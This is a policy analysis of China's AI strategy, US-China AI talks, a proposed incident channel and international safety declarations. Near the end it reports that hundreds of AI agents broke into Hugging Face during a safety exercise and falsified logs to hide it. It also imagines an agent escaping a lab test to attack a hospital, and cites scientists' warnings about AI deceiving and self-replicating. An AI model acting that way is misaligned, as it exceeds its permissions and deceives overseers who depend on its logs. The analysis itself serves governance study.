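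If Washington enforces the rules, Beijing will find it much harder to protect Huawei without slowing China's AI laboratories. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that DeepSeek plans to train its next major model, V5, mainly on Huawei chips in 2027, but most other large companies still depend on Nvidia's software for training. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong says Beijing's key priority is to wean the country off American technology within two to three years. If the United States sped up its AI development before then, the timing would be bad for China.

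### The Manus sale and the copying dispute

Beijing also tries to keep Chinese technology from leaving the country. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a company whose AI agent can carry out research, programming and other tasks. Manus's Chinese founders had moved the business to Singapore, but Chinese officials began reviewing the deal in January 2026 and blocked it that April.

Manus was not a frontier laboratory and built its agent largely on other companies' models, including an American one, so no frontier model was at stake in Beijing's decision to keep it. The decision suggests that officials see engineers and successful applications as strategic assets too. It also shows that moving abroad may not free Chinese founders to sell to an American company. That could make foreign investors more reluctant to fund them, a risk Beijing seems willing to accept.

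American laboratories accuse Chinese ones of taking their technology through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. Companies often use this method legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models, but American companies forbid rivals from using it on theirs.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Kyle Chan notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described similar campaigns, and that the American companies now share information to stop them. China's Foreign Ministry has called such accusations groundless and an attack on the country's AI industry. The claims are hard to check from outside because the American companies control most of the evidence, but three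 of them have described the same pattern.

Kyle Chan takes the campaigns seriously but doubts that they fully explain China's progress. Distillation can improve a model only so far, and American researchers recognise original work in Chinese laboratories' papers. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way for models to process long texts with less computing and memory.

Copying would probably help China less if American AI development accelerated. A Chinese laboratory can distil a model only if it can get the model's answers. If American companies kept their strongest research models in-house, Chinese developers would have to steal those models, follow published papers or develop their own methods. China's lag of several months might then grow, even if its researchers were working as well as before.

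### Superintelligence or diffusion?

Specialists disagree about what Beijing is trying to achieve. Kyle Chan doesn't think Chinese policymakers are aiming for AGI. He sees China running several races at once, for efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world. In the Brookings discussion, Edelman said American laboratories were "chasing the prize" while the Chinese government and its laboratories were "chasing the application".

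The spending gives this view considerable support. AI Plus promotes the use of AI, and robotics is a major priority in the current five-year plan. The robot maker Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chinese companies also give away many of their best models. This is a good way to win users, but it makes little sense for a country that expects everything to depend on having the strongest model. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

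Several company founders are more ambitious. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said his company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference that AGI was only the beginning and the final aim was superintelligence, AI that surpasses people. Alibaba sells computing power, so Wu has a commercial reason to talk this way. Still, Alibaba is one of the few Chinese companies that could afford to try, and Beijing has not publicly told it to stop.

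The state also directly supports some AGI research. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with government backing. In 2023 its director, Zhu Songchun, urged the government to treat AGI as seriously as the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and a satellite. But Zhu has long doubted that ever larger language models will lead to general intelligence, and he favours systems that learn from little data. His institute shows that officials will pay for AGI research, but it is weaker evidence that they want to copy the American approach of training ever larger models.

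Military demand is harder to judge. Strider and SCSP link the data centres to military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. Kyle Chan agrees that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. Most of what an army wants from AI, such as drones that recognise targets or software that plans supplies, doesn't require superintelligence. Cyber operations may be an exception, because a stronger general model can find more weaknesses. If American models began breaking easily into Chinese networks, China's generals would have a practical reason to ask for frontier models, whatever they thought about AGI.

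The consultancy Creative Strategies uses the most competitive language, arguing in *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* that China sees AI as an arms race between countries and may build capacity before the business case looks attractive. Yet it describes the goal as keeping Chinese AI running even if foreigners cut off supplies. Kyle Chan could agree with that goal, since diffusion also needs secure chips.

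The evidence suggests that Beijing's current policy is diffusion. Its programmes set targets for adoption, its officials turned away chips that would have helped frontier training, and it has not pooled the country's compute in one national project. It is less clear what Beijing would want under other conditions. Kyle Chan himself attributes China's emphasis on efficiency and adoption partly to shortages of compute and capital. A government that can't win by building the largest models has good reason to play down their importance, and Beijing may change its view if the shortage ends.

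The two aims also overlap in practice. AI Plus includes scientific research, and an agent that can write software for a bank can also write some of the software for training the next model. Chinese companies could automate much of their AI research for ordinary commercial reasons, without anyone in the Politburo deciding to pursue superintelligence.

### What this means if American AI speeds up

If Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through its economy, it might not respond to an American acceleration at first, because officials would still judge their success by factories, hospitals and exports. They might welcome the acceleration if the new methods leaked quickly and Chinese companies could build cheaper versions. They would probably respond once the American lead began to affect something they already cared about, such as military power, cyber security or sales of Chinese goods.

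China could switch quickly from diffusion to a race, because both use many of the same engineers, power stations and data centres. Some of the hardware would be less useful in a race, because Chinese chips have generally been better at running finished models than at training new ones. DeepSeek's plans for V5 suggest that this is changing.

If China's leaders already want superintelligence and are keeping quiet about it, an acceleration would change their methods more than their goal. They would have less reason to wait for signs of harm and more reason to concentrate chips in a few laboratories immediately. They would probably also stop turning away Nvidia chips, if Washington still allowed their sale.

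Compute would limit the response in both cases. Chinese manufacturers aim to raise advanced chip production from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year within one or two years, according to a Nikkei report that Kyle Chan cites. (A wafer is a silicon disc that holds many chips.) That expansion is already under way and is short of equipment, so extra money might not speed it up much. Electricity is less of a problem. Edelman says China has more spare grid capacity than the United States and is adding more.

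Beijing's quickest option would be to take existing chips from other users. A tenth of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate would be about 270,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a very large training project. But the chips are of different makes and sit in many data centres, some abroad, so officials could not simply combine them. Beijing could probably still assemble enough within months for one or two serious attempts at the frontier. Matching several American companies that were each running thousands of automated researchers would be much harder.

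Beijing would also have to take many of those chips from the companies that supply AI to factories, hospitals and government offices. If it began to do that and accepted missing its AI Plus targets as a result, that would be strong evidence that it had decided to race.

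## Official talks between China and the United States on AI

If China wanted to hold back on condition that the United States did too, it would have to propose this to the US government. Officials or leaders of the two countries have discussed AI at five main meetings since May 2024. They have agreed to keep talking, to warn each other of serious accidents and to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans. None of these agreements limits the models that either country may build.

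### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, and Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese team.

The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI, and they complained about China's misuse of the technology. They had told reporters beforehand that their export controls were not up for negotiation. The Chinese objected to those controls and argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Each side published its own account, and the two governments held no second round while Biden was president.

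On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, along with a promise to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The nuclear statement is narrow. Either country may still use AI to detect incoming missiles, choose targets or advise the leader who makes the decision, and neither can inspect the other's systems. Both governments also gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to launch its missiles. But Beijing had suspended nuclear arms control talks that July over American arms sales to Taiwan. It still joined a statement about nuclear weapons four months later, which is some evidence that it can treat a shared danger from AI separately from its other disputes.

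Little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, which draws on the news agency AFP.

### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed the agreement on 19 May. Guo said the two countries should promote the development of AI and improve its governance, the same aims Xi presents to the Party.

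Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had a more specific aim, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from public release because hackers might exploit it. A rule to keep such models from non-state actors would suit both governments and leave each free to build stronger ones.

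Diplomats and technology officials had run the Geneva round, but by May 2026 the two countries' trade negotiators were doing most of the coordination on AI, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University in Shanghai. One practical reason, according to Fudan's analysts, was that the trade teams already met often. The analysts expected the dialogue to focus more on export controls and the governance of models. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might create a better atmosphere.

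In July Reuters reported that the first US-China AI talks under Trump would be held in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed that the agenda would cover the risks of frontier models and the tensions caused by competition over them.

### Washington, September 2026

The negotiators met on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles economic policy, led the Chinese team. Bessent led the American one, with the trade representative, Jamieson Greer.

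Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that he told CNBC he also wanted to start discussing protocols for the main risks, including runaway AI agents and non-state actors. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the same meeting mostly as trade talks and covered AI in one sentence at the end.

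Four days later Xi met Trump at the White House. In Xinhua's readout, Xi called both countries major AI powers that compete but can cooperate even more. He said each should use its strengths "rather than guard against each other", which was probably a complaint about American technology controls. He supported further dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, joint efforts against its misuse, and human control of the technology. Trump said that AI mattered to the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

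Both governments then published the outcomes. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. China's Foreign Ministry included AI in an eight-point consensus, which the Indian newspaper Mint summarised. China's Commerce Ministry added details about who would run the talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

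| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An AI dialogue on risks and benefits, led by He and Bessent under the trade consultations |
| Next round | By November 2026 | Before the end of November |
| Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
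| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The accounts differ only in what they call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. He wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term, which the Chinese side neither confirmed nor denied. Beijing kept its own wording in its documents. Because Trump applies the term to all AI, the White House text is not evidence that Xi agreed to negotiate about machines that surpass people.

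Nobody explained which incidents would count. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

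### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent described his plans for the dialogue in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, pointed out that he made no commitment to limit AI development.

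Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its rules on Chinese access to chips. Four senior Chinese officials joined Xi, including He and Foreign Minister Wang Yi. Afterwards, the Americans described two agreements on AI that are missing from the Chinese account.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least some minimum limits on superintelligence. When the interviewer asked what "minimum" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to HK01's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes this as an agreement to "establish" guardrails, but Trump's words support only the weaker claim that the two leaders liked the idea of some limits.

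The second is that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed to this, but he described its scope in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One version covered "any military decisions". The other was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would leave out a small drone attack.

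Xinhua mentions neither agreement. In its readout of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. According to the readout, Trump proposed more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "superintelligence". Xinhua thus kept Trump's term for the technology, although Xi's remarks refer to AI.

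Neither government mentioned the military commitment in its written statements after the talks, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Xi may well have said something like it, since it fits his general call for human control. But China has not publicly adopted it, so it is much weaker evidence than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both governments put in writing.

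The wording would also be hard to apply, since a human would still be "involved" if an officer approved a hundred targets a minute. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He warned that unless the two countries define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendation.

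### Xi's call for coordination and Trump's refusal

On the day he met Xi, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI [super intelligence]", according to Yonhap's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) and the Brazilian magazine Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* contrasted Trump's position with Xi's appeal for cooperation on safety.

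The contrast is weak evidence that Xi would accept limits, though it makes him look like the more cautious leader. In Shenzhen he asked for communication and coordination, which a hotline and an exchange of testing methods would largely satisfy. He did not propose inspections or a cap on training.

Trump's refusal also makes it easier for Xi to call for coordination in front of other governments, because there is little chance that Washington will answer with a detailed proposal for both countries to slow down. If an American president made such a proposal, Xi would have to accept it, negotiate or explain his refusal, and outsiders would learn far more about his priorities. Trump recently told CBS that he doesn't oppose guardrails, provided they don't put the United States behind China, so such a proposal is possible, though unlikely.

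### The November round of the dialogue

The two sides confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round, according to United Daily News. Their teams had been meeting in person and online to work out the agenda and participants. The suspension of China's metals export ban was due to expire on the same day, so Bessent and He had trade matters to settle too.

Whether the round took place on that date, and what it produced, is unconfirmed. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that as of 17 November, ten days before the planned meeting, the governments still hadn't said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Xi and Trump have another chance to settle these details in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

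Analysts expected little from the November round. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that she expected no major breakthrough, but said even a modest agreement could be a basis for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for each side to explain how it sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them.

### How an incident channel would work

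If an AI agent escaped from a test at a laboratory in Hangzhou and started shutting down computers at an American hospital, the United States might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese state. An incident channel is meant to let Beijing quickly explain that it was an accident and help stop the agent.

The laboratory would first have to notice the problem and report it to the Chinese government. Paul Triolo, who read Xi's 2025 speech as a bid for AI supremacy, told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents.

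Existing rules cover part of this. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cyber incidents within hours, but a laboratory might not think the rule applied to a strange result in its own test. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, which would be far too slow to stop an attack in progress.

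Chinese officials would next have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report to Washington. Triolo thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country was likely to trigger a notification. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. The Hangzhou agent would meet both tests, but an agent that entered an American website without damaging anything would meet only Triolo's.

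With a high threshold, the warning might arrive after the hospital had closed. A low threshold would produce more warnings, and probably earlier ones, but it would also force each government to reveal more about what its models can do.

The message would then need to reach somebody who understood it. Triolo expects dedicated technical staff to run the channel, from either existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. China's national computer emergency centre would be an obvious candidate because it already handles network attacks. Sisson added that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

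The staff would also have to protect secrets. To stop the agent, the Americans would need to know which accounts and network addresses it was using, how it got in and how to cut it off. They wouldn't need the model or the laboratory's training methods. But even a short technical description could reveal a flaw in Chinese systems or an ability they didn't know China had. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful when relations were tense, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected this kind of information.

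China's record with other hotlines gives some reason for doubt. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Technical staff might be more willing to answer than a minister, because their calls are less of a political gesture. But they would still need their superiors' permission, which they might not get in a crisis.

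Deliberate attacks would be harder to handle than accidents. Sisson counts both as possible AI incidents, but a government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to report it. It could use the channel to deny involvement, but the other side would have little reason to believe the denial without technical evidence. The channel would be more useful against criminals, whom neither government wants to protect.

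### What the channel could do in an acceleration

If American laboratories automated their research, they would probably run many more agents with less supervision, and some of those agents might break into systems abroad. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. If a similar group broke into a Chinese power company's systems, a prompt explanation from the US government could keep China from treating the break-in as an American attack.

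The dialogue could also help in less visible ways. If the two countries had already compared their methods for testing models, Chinese experts would find it easier to judge an American warning about loss of control. And if Beijing decided to offer a limit in return for an American one, He Lifeng could take the offer to Bessent without first setting up new talks.

But an acceleration could widen the American lead without producing anything to report. The American laboratories' models might improve every week without escaping or harming anyone. The channel gives China no right to know about this progress, to inspect the laboratories or to ask them to stop. Similarly, the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 helped them avoid an accidental war but did not stop them from building missiles.

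A warning could even make China race harder. If Washington reported that an experimental agent had broken through several layers of security, Beijing would learn about the danger but also how strong the American model was. Some Chinese officials would ask for better safeguards, while others would ask for a Chinese agent that could do the same. Knowing this, American officials would have a reason to keep quiet about the incidents that revealed most about their models' capabilities.

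Bessent doesn't seem to think the dialogue should try to slow development. He told CNBC in September that OpenAI's managers were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and that laboratories could slow their research whenever they liked. Under that view, the two governments would help each other deal with accidents and leave the pace of development to American companies.

### Why Beijing is talking

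One explanation is that China's leaders want to manage a danger they share with the Americans. Analysts told AFP before the May summit that Xi and Trump both worried about autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and bioweapons designed with AI. This fits Xi's repeated appeals for human control and China's recent technical guidance on runaway agents. But Beijing's public account of the September talks in New York adds little support, because the specific risks on record came from Bessent.

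Beijing may also want access to American technology. The Chinese delegation complained about export controls in Geneva, Xi alluded to them in Washington, and Fudan's analysts expected the trade teams to take them up. Running AI talks through trade negotiators makes a bargain easier, since the same two people could discuss chips and safety on one day.

If China's main aim was access to chips, the talks have gone badly. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the best Nvidia chip China could buy. Even so, Xi repeated his call for coordination on AI, which suggests that he wants more from the talks than chips, or expects to get them later.

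The third explanation is that Beijing mainly wants calmer relations with Washington. In May the two leaders agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), and Xi has used nearly the same phrase at both meetings since. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi gave AI one sentence at the end of his remarks, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, illegal migration and telephone fraud. Analysts cited by CBS News similarly valued the September agreements because working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

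Chinese state media and commentators instead say that Washington asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead. Asia Times (2026) reports that they also expected tighter American controls and thought these would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. This account flatters readers at home and is weak evidence of what Xi wants. If he believed it, though, he would have less reason to make concessions now, since he would expect to be in a stronger position later.

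The desire for calmer relations best explains why trade officials run the talks, why AI gets so little space in the Chinese accounts of them, and why Xi kept them going after new chip controls. It is compatible with real concern about accidents, because a runaway AI agent that looked like an attack would damage relations. But talks meant to keep relations calm could also stop when relations worsen. China broke off nuclear talks over Taiwan in 2024, and in Shenzhen Xi again linked Taiwan to the stability of the whole relationship.

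Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He says cooperation is harder because China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks the talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

An acceleration would test that judgement, because Chinese leaders might stop believing they could catch up. He Lifeng could then ask Bessent for something the talks have not yet covered, such as notice of the largest training runs or a shared limit on automated research. If he offered to open Chinese laboratories to the same checks, that would be the first firm evidence from these talks that China would hold back if the United States did.

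## China in safety summits and scientists' dialogues

Chinese officials have also discussed AI safety at international summits and signed several general declarations there. Some of China's best-known AI researchers went much further in Beijing in March 2024, when they joined foreign colleagues in proposing that no AI system should be able to improve itself without human approval. No government endorsed the proposal, so its value as evidence of what China would do depends on how much these scientists influence the country's leaders.

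### What China signed at the summits

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague, also in 2023.

| Meeting | Who represented China | Document | China's decision | Official reason for declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
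| Bletchley, November 2023 | A vice minister of science | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Signed | |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Officials, at the ministerial meeting only | Ministerial statement, including work on thresholds for severe risk | Did not join | None known |
| Paris, February 2025 | A vice premier | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | |
| Delhi, February 2026 | A vice minister of science | Declaration on secure and trustworthy AI | Signed | |
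| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | A government delegation | Call to action | Endorsed | |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | A Foreign Ministry arms control official | Blueprint for Action | Did not endorse | None known |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | A Foreign Ministry arms control official | Pathways to Action | Did not endorse | None known |

At the Bletchley summit, China joined the United States and 26 other countries in warning that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental, but the signatories accepted no obligations.

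CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* explains that the organisers used the Bletchley invitation list and invited China only to the ministerial meeting. There, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as models that learn to evade human oversight. China attended but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). A deal on conditional restraint would need such thresholds, but the ministers had only promised to develop them, so China wasn't refusing a limit on its models.

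At the Paris summit, China signed a statement that the United States and Britain refused to sign. The statement contained little about extreme risks, so Beijing gave up almost nothing by signing, and doing so made it look more cooperative than Washington.

In Delhi, the vice minister, Chen Jiachang, presented Xi's 2023 Initiative and spoke about helping developing countries, according to I-AIIG (2026), an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) described China as "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year. China, the United States and 84 other countries endorsed the declaration, which included no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

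China has become less willing to sign documents on military AI. It endorsed a modest call to action in The Hague in 2023 but declined the more detailed Blueprint in Seoul the next year, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. GZERO Media (2024) reported that the 60 countries that adopted the Blueprint promised to keep humans in control of "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Yet two months later, Xi affirmed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

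Beijing therefore probably did not object to human control itself. It may have disliked the Blueprint's wider wording, or preferred to make the promise directly to Washington in return for the same one. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning did not explain the refusal when she described China's part in the summit. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) complained that foreign media had "hyped" it.

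Neither China nor the United States endorsed the outcome document in A Coruña, the first time both had stayed out, according to the Singapore research school RSIS (2026). Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45 endorsing countries in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The head of China's delegation, Li Chijiang, said weapons must always remain under human control. In its readout, China also promised to advance its military use of AI without "engaging in an AI arms race", as translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

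Jin Liang, a *Beijing Daily* reporter, suggested that China had declined because the principles were too vague and could preserve the West's technological lead. He wrote that China was catching up quickly in military AI and needed room to develop its own systems, and that neither China nor the United States could easily check whether the other was complying. Chinese leaders could also raise the last two objections to a limit on frontier AI, but this was Jin's own analysis and the government has not adopted it.

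These decisions follow a rough pattern. China signed four broad documents and declined three meant to lead to more specific work. It signed some that were at least as vague as those it declined, so vagueness can't have been the main obstacle, contrary to what Jin suggests. But seven cases are too few to rule out other explanations for the pattern, such as dislike of texts that American allies had drafted. None of the seven documents would have capped anyone's training, so they are weak evidence of whether China would accept a cap.

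### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are private meetings of scientists and governance experts. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started them in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the technology company Baidu.

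Participants at the first meeting, near Oxford, called for coordinated global action to keep uncontrolled frontier AI from posing unacceptable risks. Zhang wanted governments and companies to "invest heavily" in safety research, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

They agreed on something more specific in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* warns of catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes" and proposes red lines as a way for countries to coordinate. The signatories wanted to prohibit AI systems that could do any of the following:

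- copy or improve themselves without human approval
- seek power
- help people build weapons of mass destruction
- carry out serious cyberattacks on their own
- deceive the people who made them

The first red line is the most relevant to an American acceleration. Under it, no AI system could copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance", as quoted in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’*. The ban covers exact copies and new systems at least as capable as the original. An AI that could design its successor without human help would therefore cross the line, even if it never changed its own code.

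But a laboratory could automate a great deal of research without crossing the red line, which limits unsupervised self-improvement. If AI agents proposed and ran thousands of experiments while human managers approved each new model and helped to train it, the laboratory could claim to comply. The signatories didn't say how closely managers would have to follow the work, or whether they could approve a year of research in advance. The red line would slow automated research only if governments interpreted "approval and assistance" strictly.

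The signatories also wanted governments to register the largest training runs, which would give officials some warning of a dangerous model. China has not included registration in its own proposals to other governments.

### Who signed and who did not

Thirteen of the 24 people on the published list of Beijing signatories came from China. Besides Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, they included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the government. Three had led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-supported research institute. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, also signed. Two months later in Seoul, Zhipu promised not to develop models whose risks it couldn't control.

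All of them signed as individuals, so their signatures don't commit the Chinese government or their employers. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei or Tencent appears on the lists for the first four dialogues, so several of the companies that would matter most in a race have no public link to the red lines.

The day after they agreed on the statement, the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" about it, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The organisers don't name the officials or mention any promise to act on the red lines. This is weak evidence of support, because the officials may have been polite to eminent scientists without intending to change the law.

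### Venice, Shanghai and London

In Venice in September 2024, the participants discussed the institutions that could enforce such limits. They called AI safety a "global public good" and proposed international agreements to prepare for AI emergencies. They also wanted developers to give stronger assurances that their models were safe, and governments to fund research into verification. The difficulty of checking whether other countries are complying is one of the main obstacles to conditional restraint.

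The Shanghai dialogue of July 2025 was mostly about deception by AI systems. The signatories said that some systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They wanted mandatory safety tests before and after release, systems designed to be safe from the start, and red lines that an international body would help to verify. Afterwards they presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

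Two of the Shanghai signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Their signatures are probably the closest thing to an official endorsement on any of the lists, because ministry researchers risk more than a professor with a Turing Award does by signing something their superiors dislike. But the ministry itself didn't sign, and it has not adopted the red lines as policy.

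At the fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, the scientists focused on nearer dangers. They warned that within a year people with few technical skills would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could manage, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They said biological misuse was not far behind, and mentioned loss of control among the broader challenges ahead. Governments may find this declaration easier to support, since they can act against criminals without limiting their own laboratories.

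### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, many of the same people launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which represents China in discussions with other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) suggests that this structure spares the government from having to choose among competing groups.

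The association speaks for China abroad and advises the government at home. When Singer and colleagues studied it, it did not seem equipped to test frontier models itself, unlike the British and American institutes, which tested them. Some of its members can test models, and the Shanghai laboratory has done so. The association imposed no binding safety requirements on Chinese developers and could not tell a company to stop a training run.

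The association's leaders say the government supports them. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish the exact relationship. They think the government probably backs the association mainly to take part in international discussions. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name calls it a "development and safety research network". As with Party headlines, the word order only hints at priorities.

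In June 2025, Singer and colleagues suggested that the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July would be an early test of the association's influence at home. They wanted to see how seriously senior leaders treated frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. The association hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, according to a special edition of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. But the Action Plan that Li Qiang announced at the conference placed no new obligations on Chinese laboratories.

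### How the experts reach the leadership

Xue Lan has the clearest route into government. Singer and colleagues describe him as an important outside adviser to the State Council. He also chaired the expert committee that wrote China's 2021 ethics guidelines for AI. He could put a warning into a policy report that ministries would read, but he couldn't decide whether it reached the Standing Committee.

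Fu Ying knows China's foreign policy system from her years as a diplomat and is used to explaining Chinese and American officials to each other. If Washington proposed a limit on automated research, she could help Beijing judge whether the offer was serious. She is less likely to influence decisions about chips or domestic regulation.

Yao has more prestige than formal power. Xi answered a letter from him in June 2024. In the published reply, Xi praised Yao's work in education and research and asked him to keep training talented scientists. The reply shows that the leadership values Yao, but it isn't evidence that Xi has asked him about loss of control over AI.

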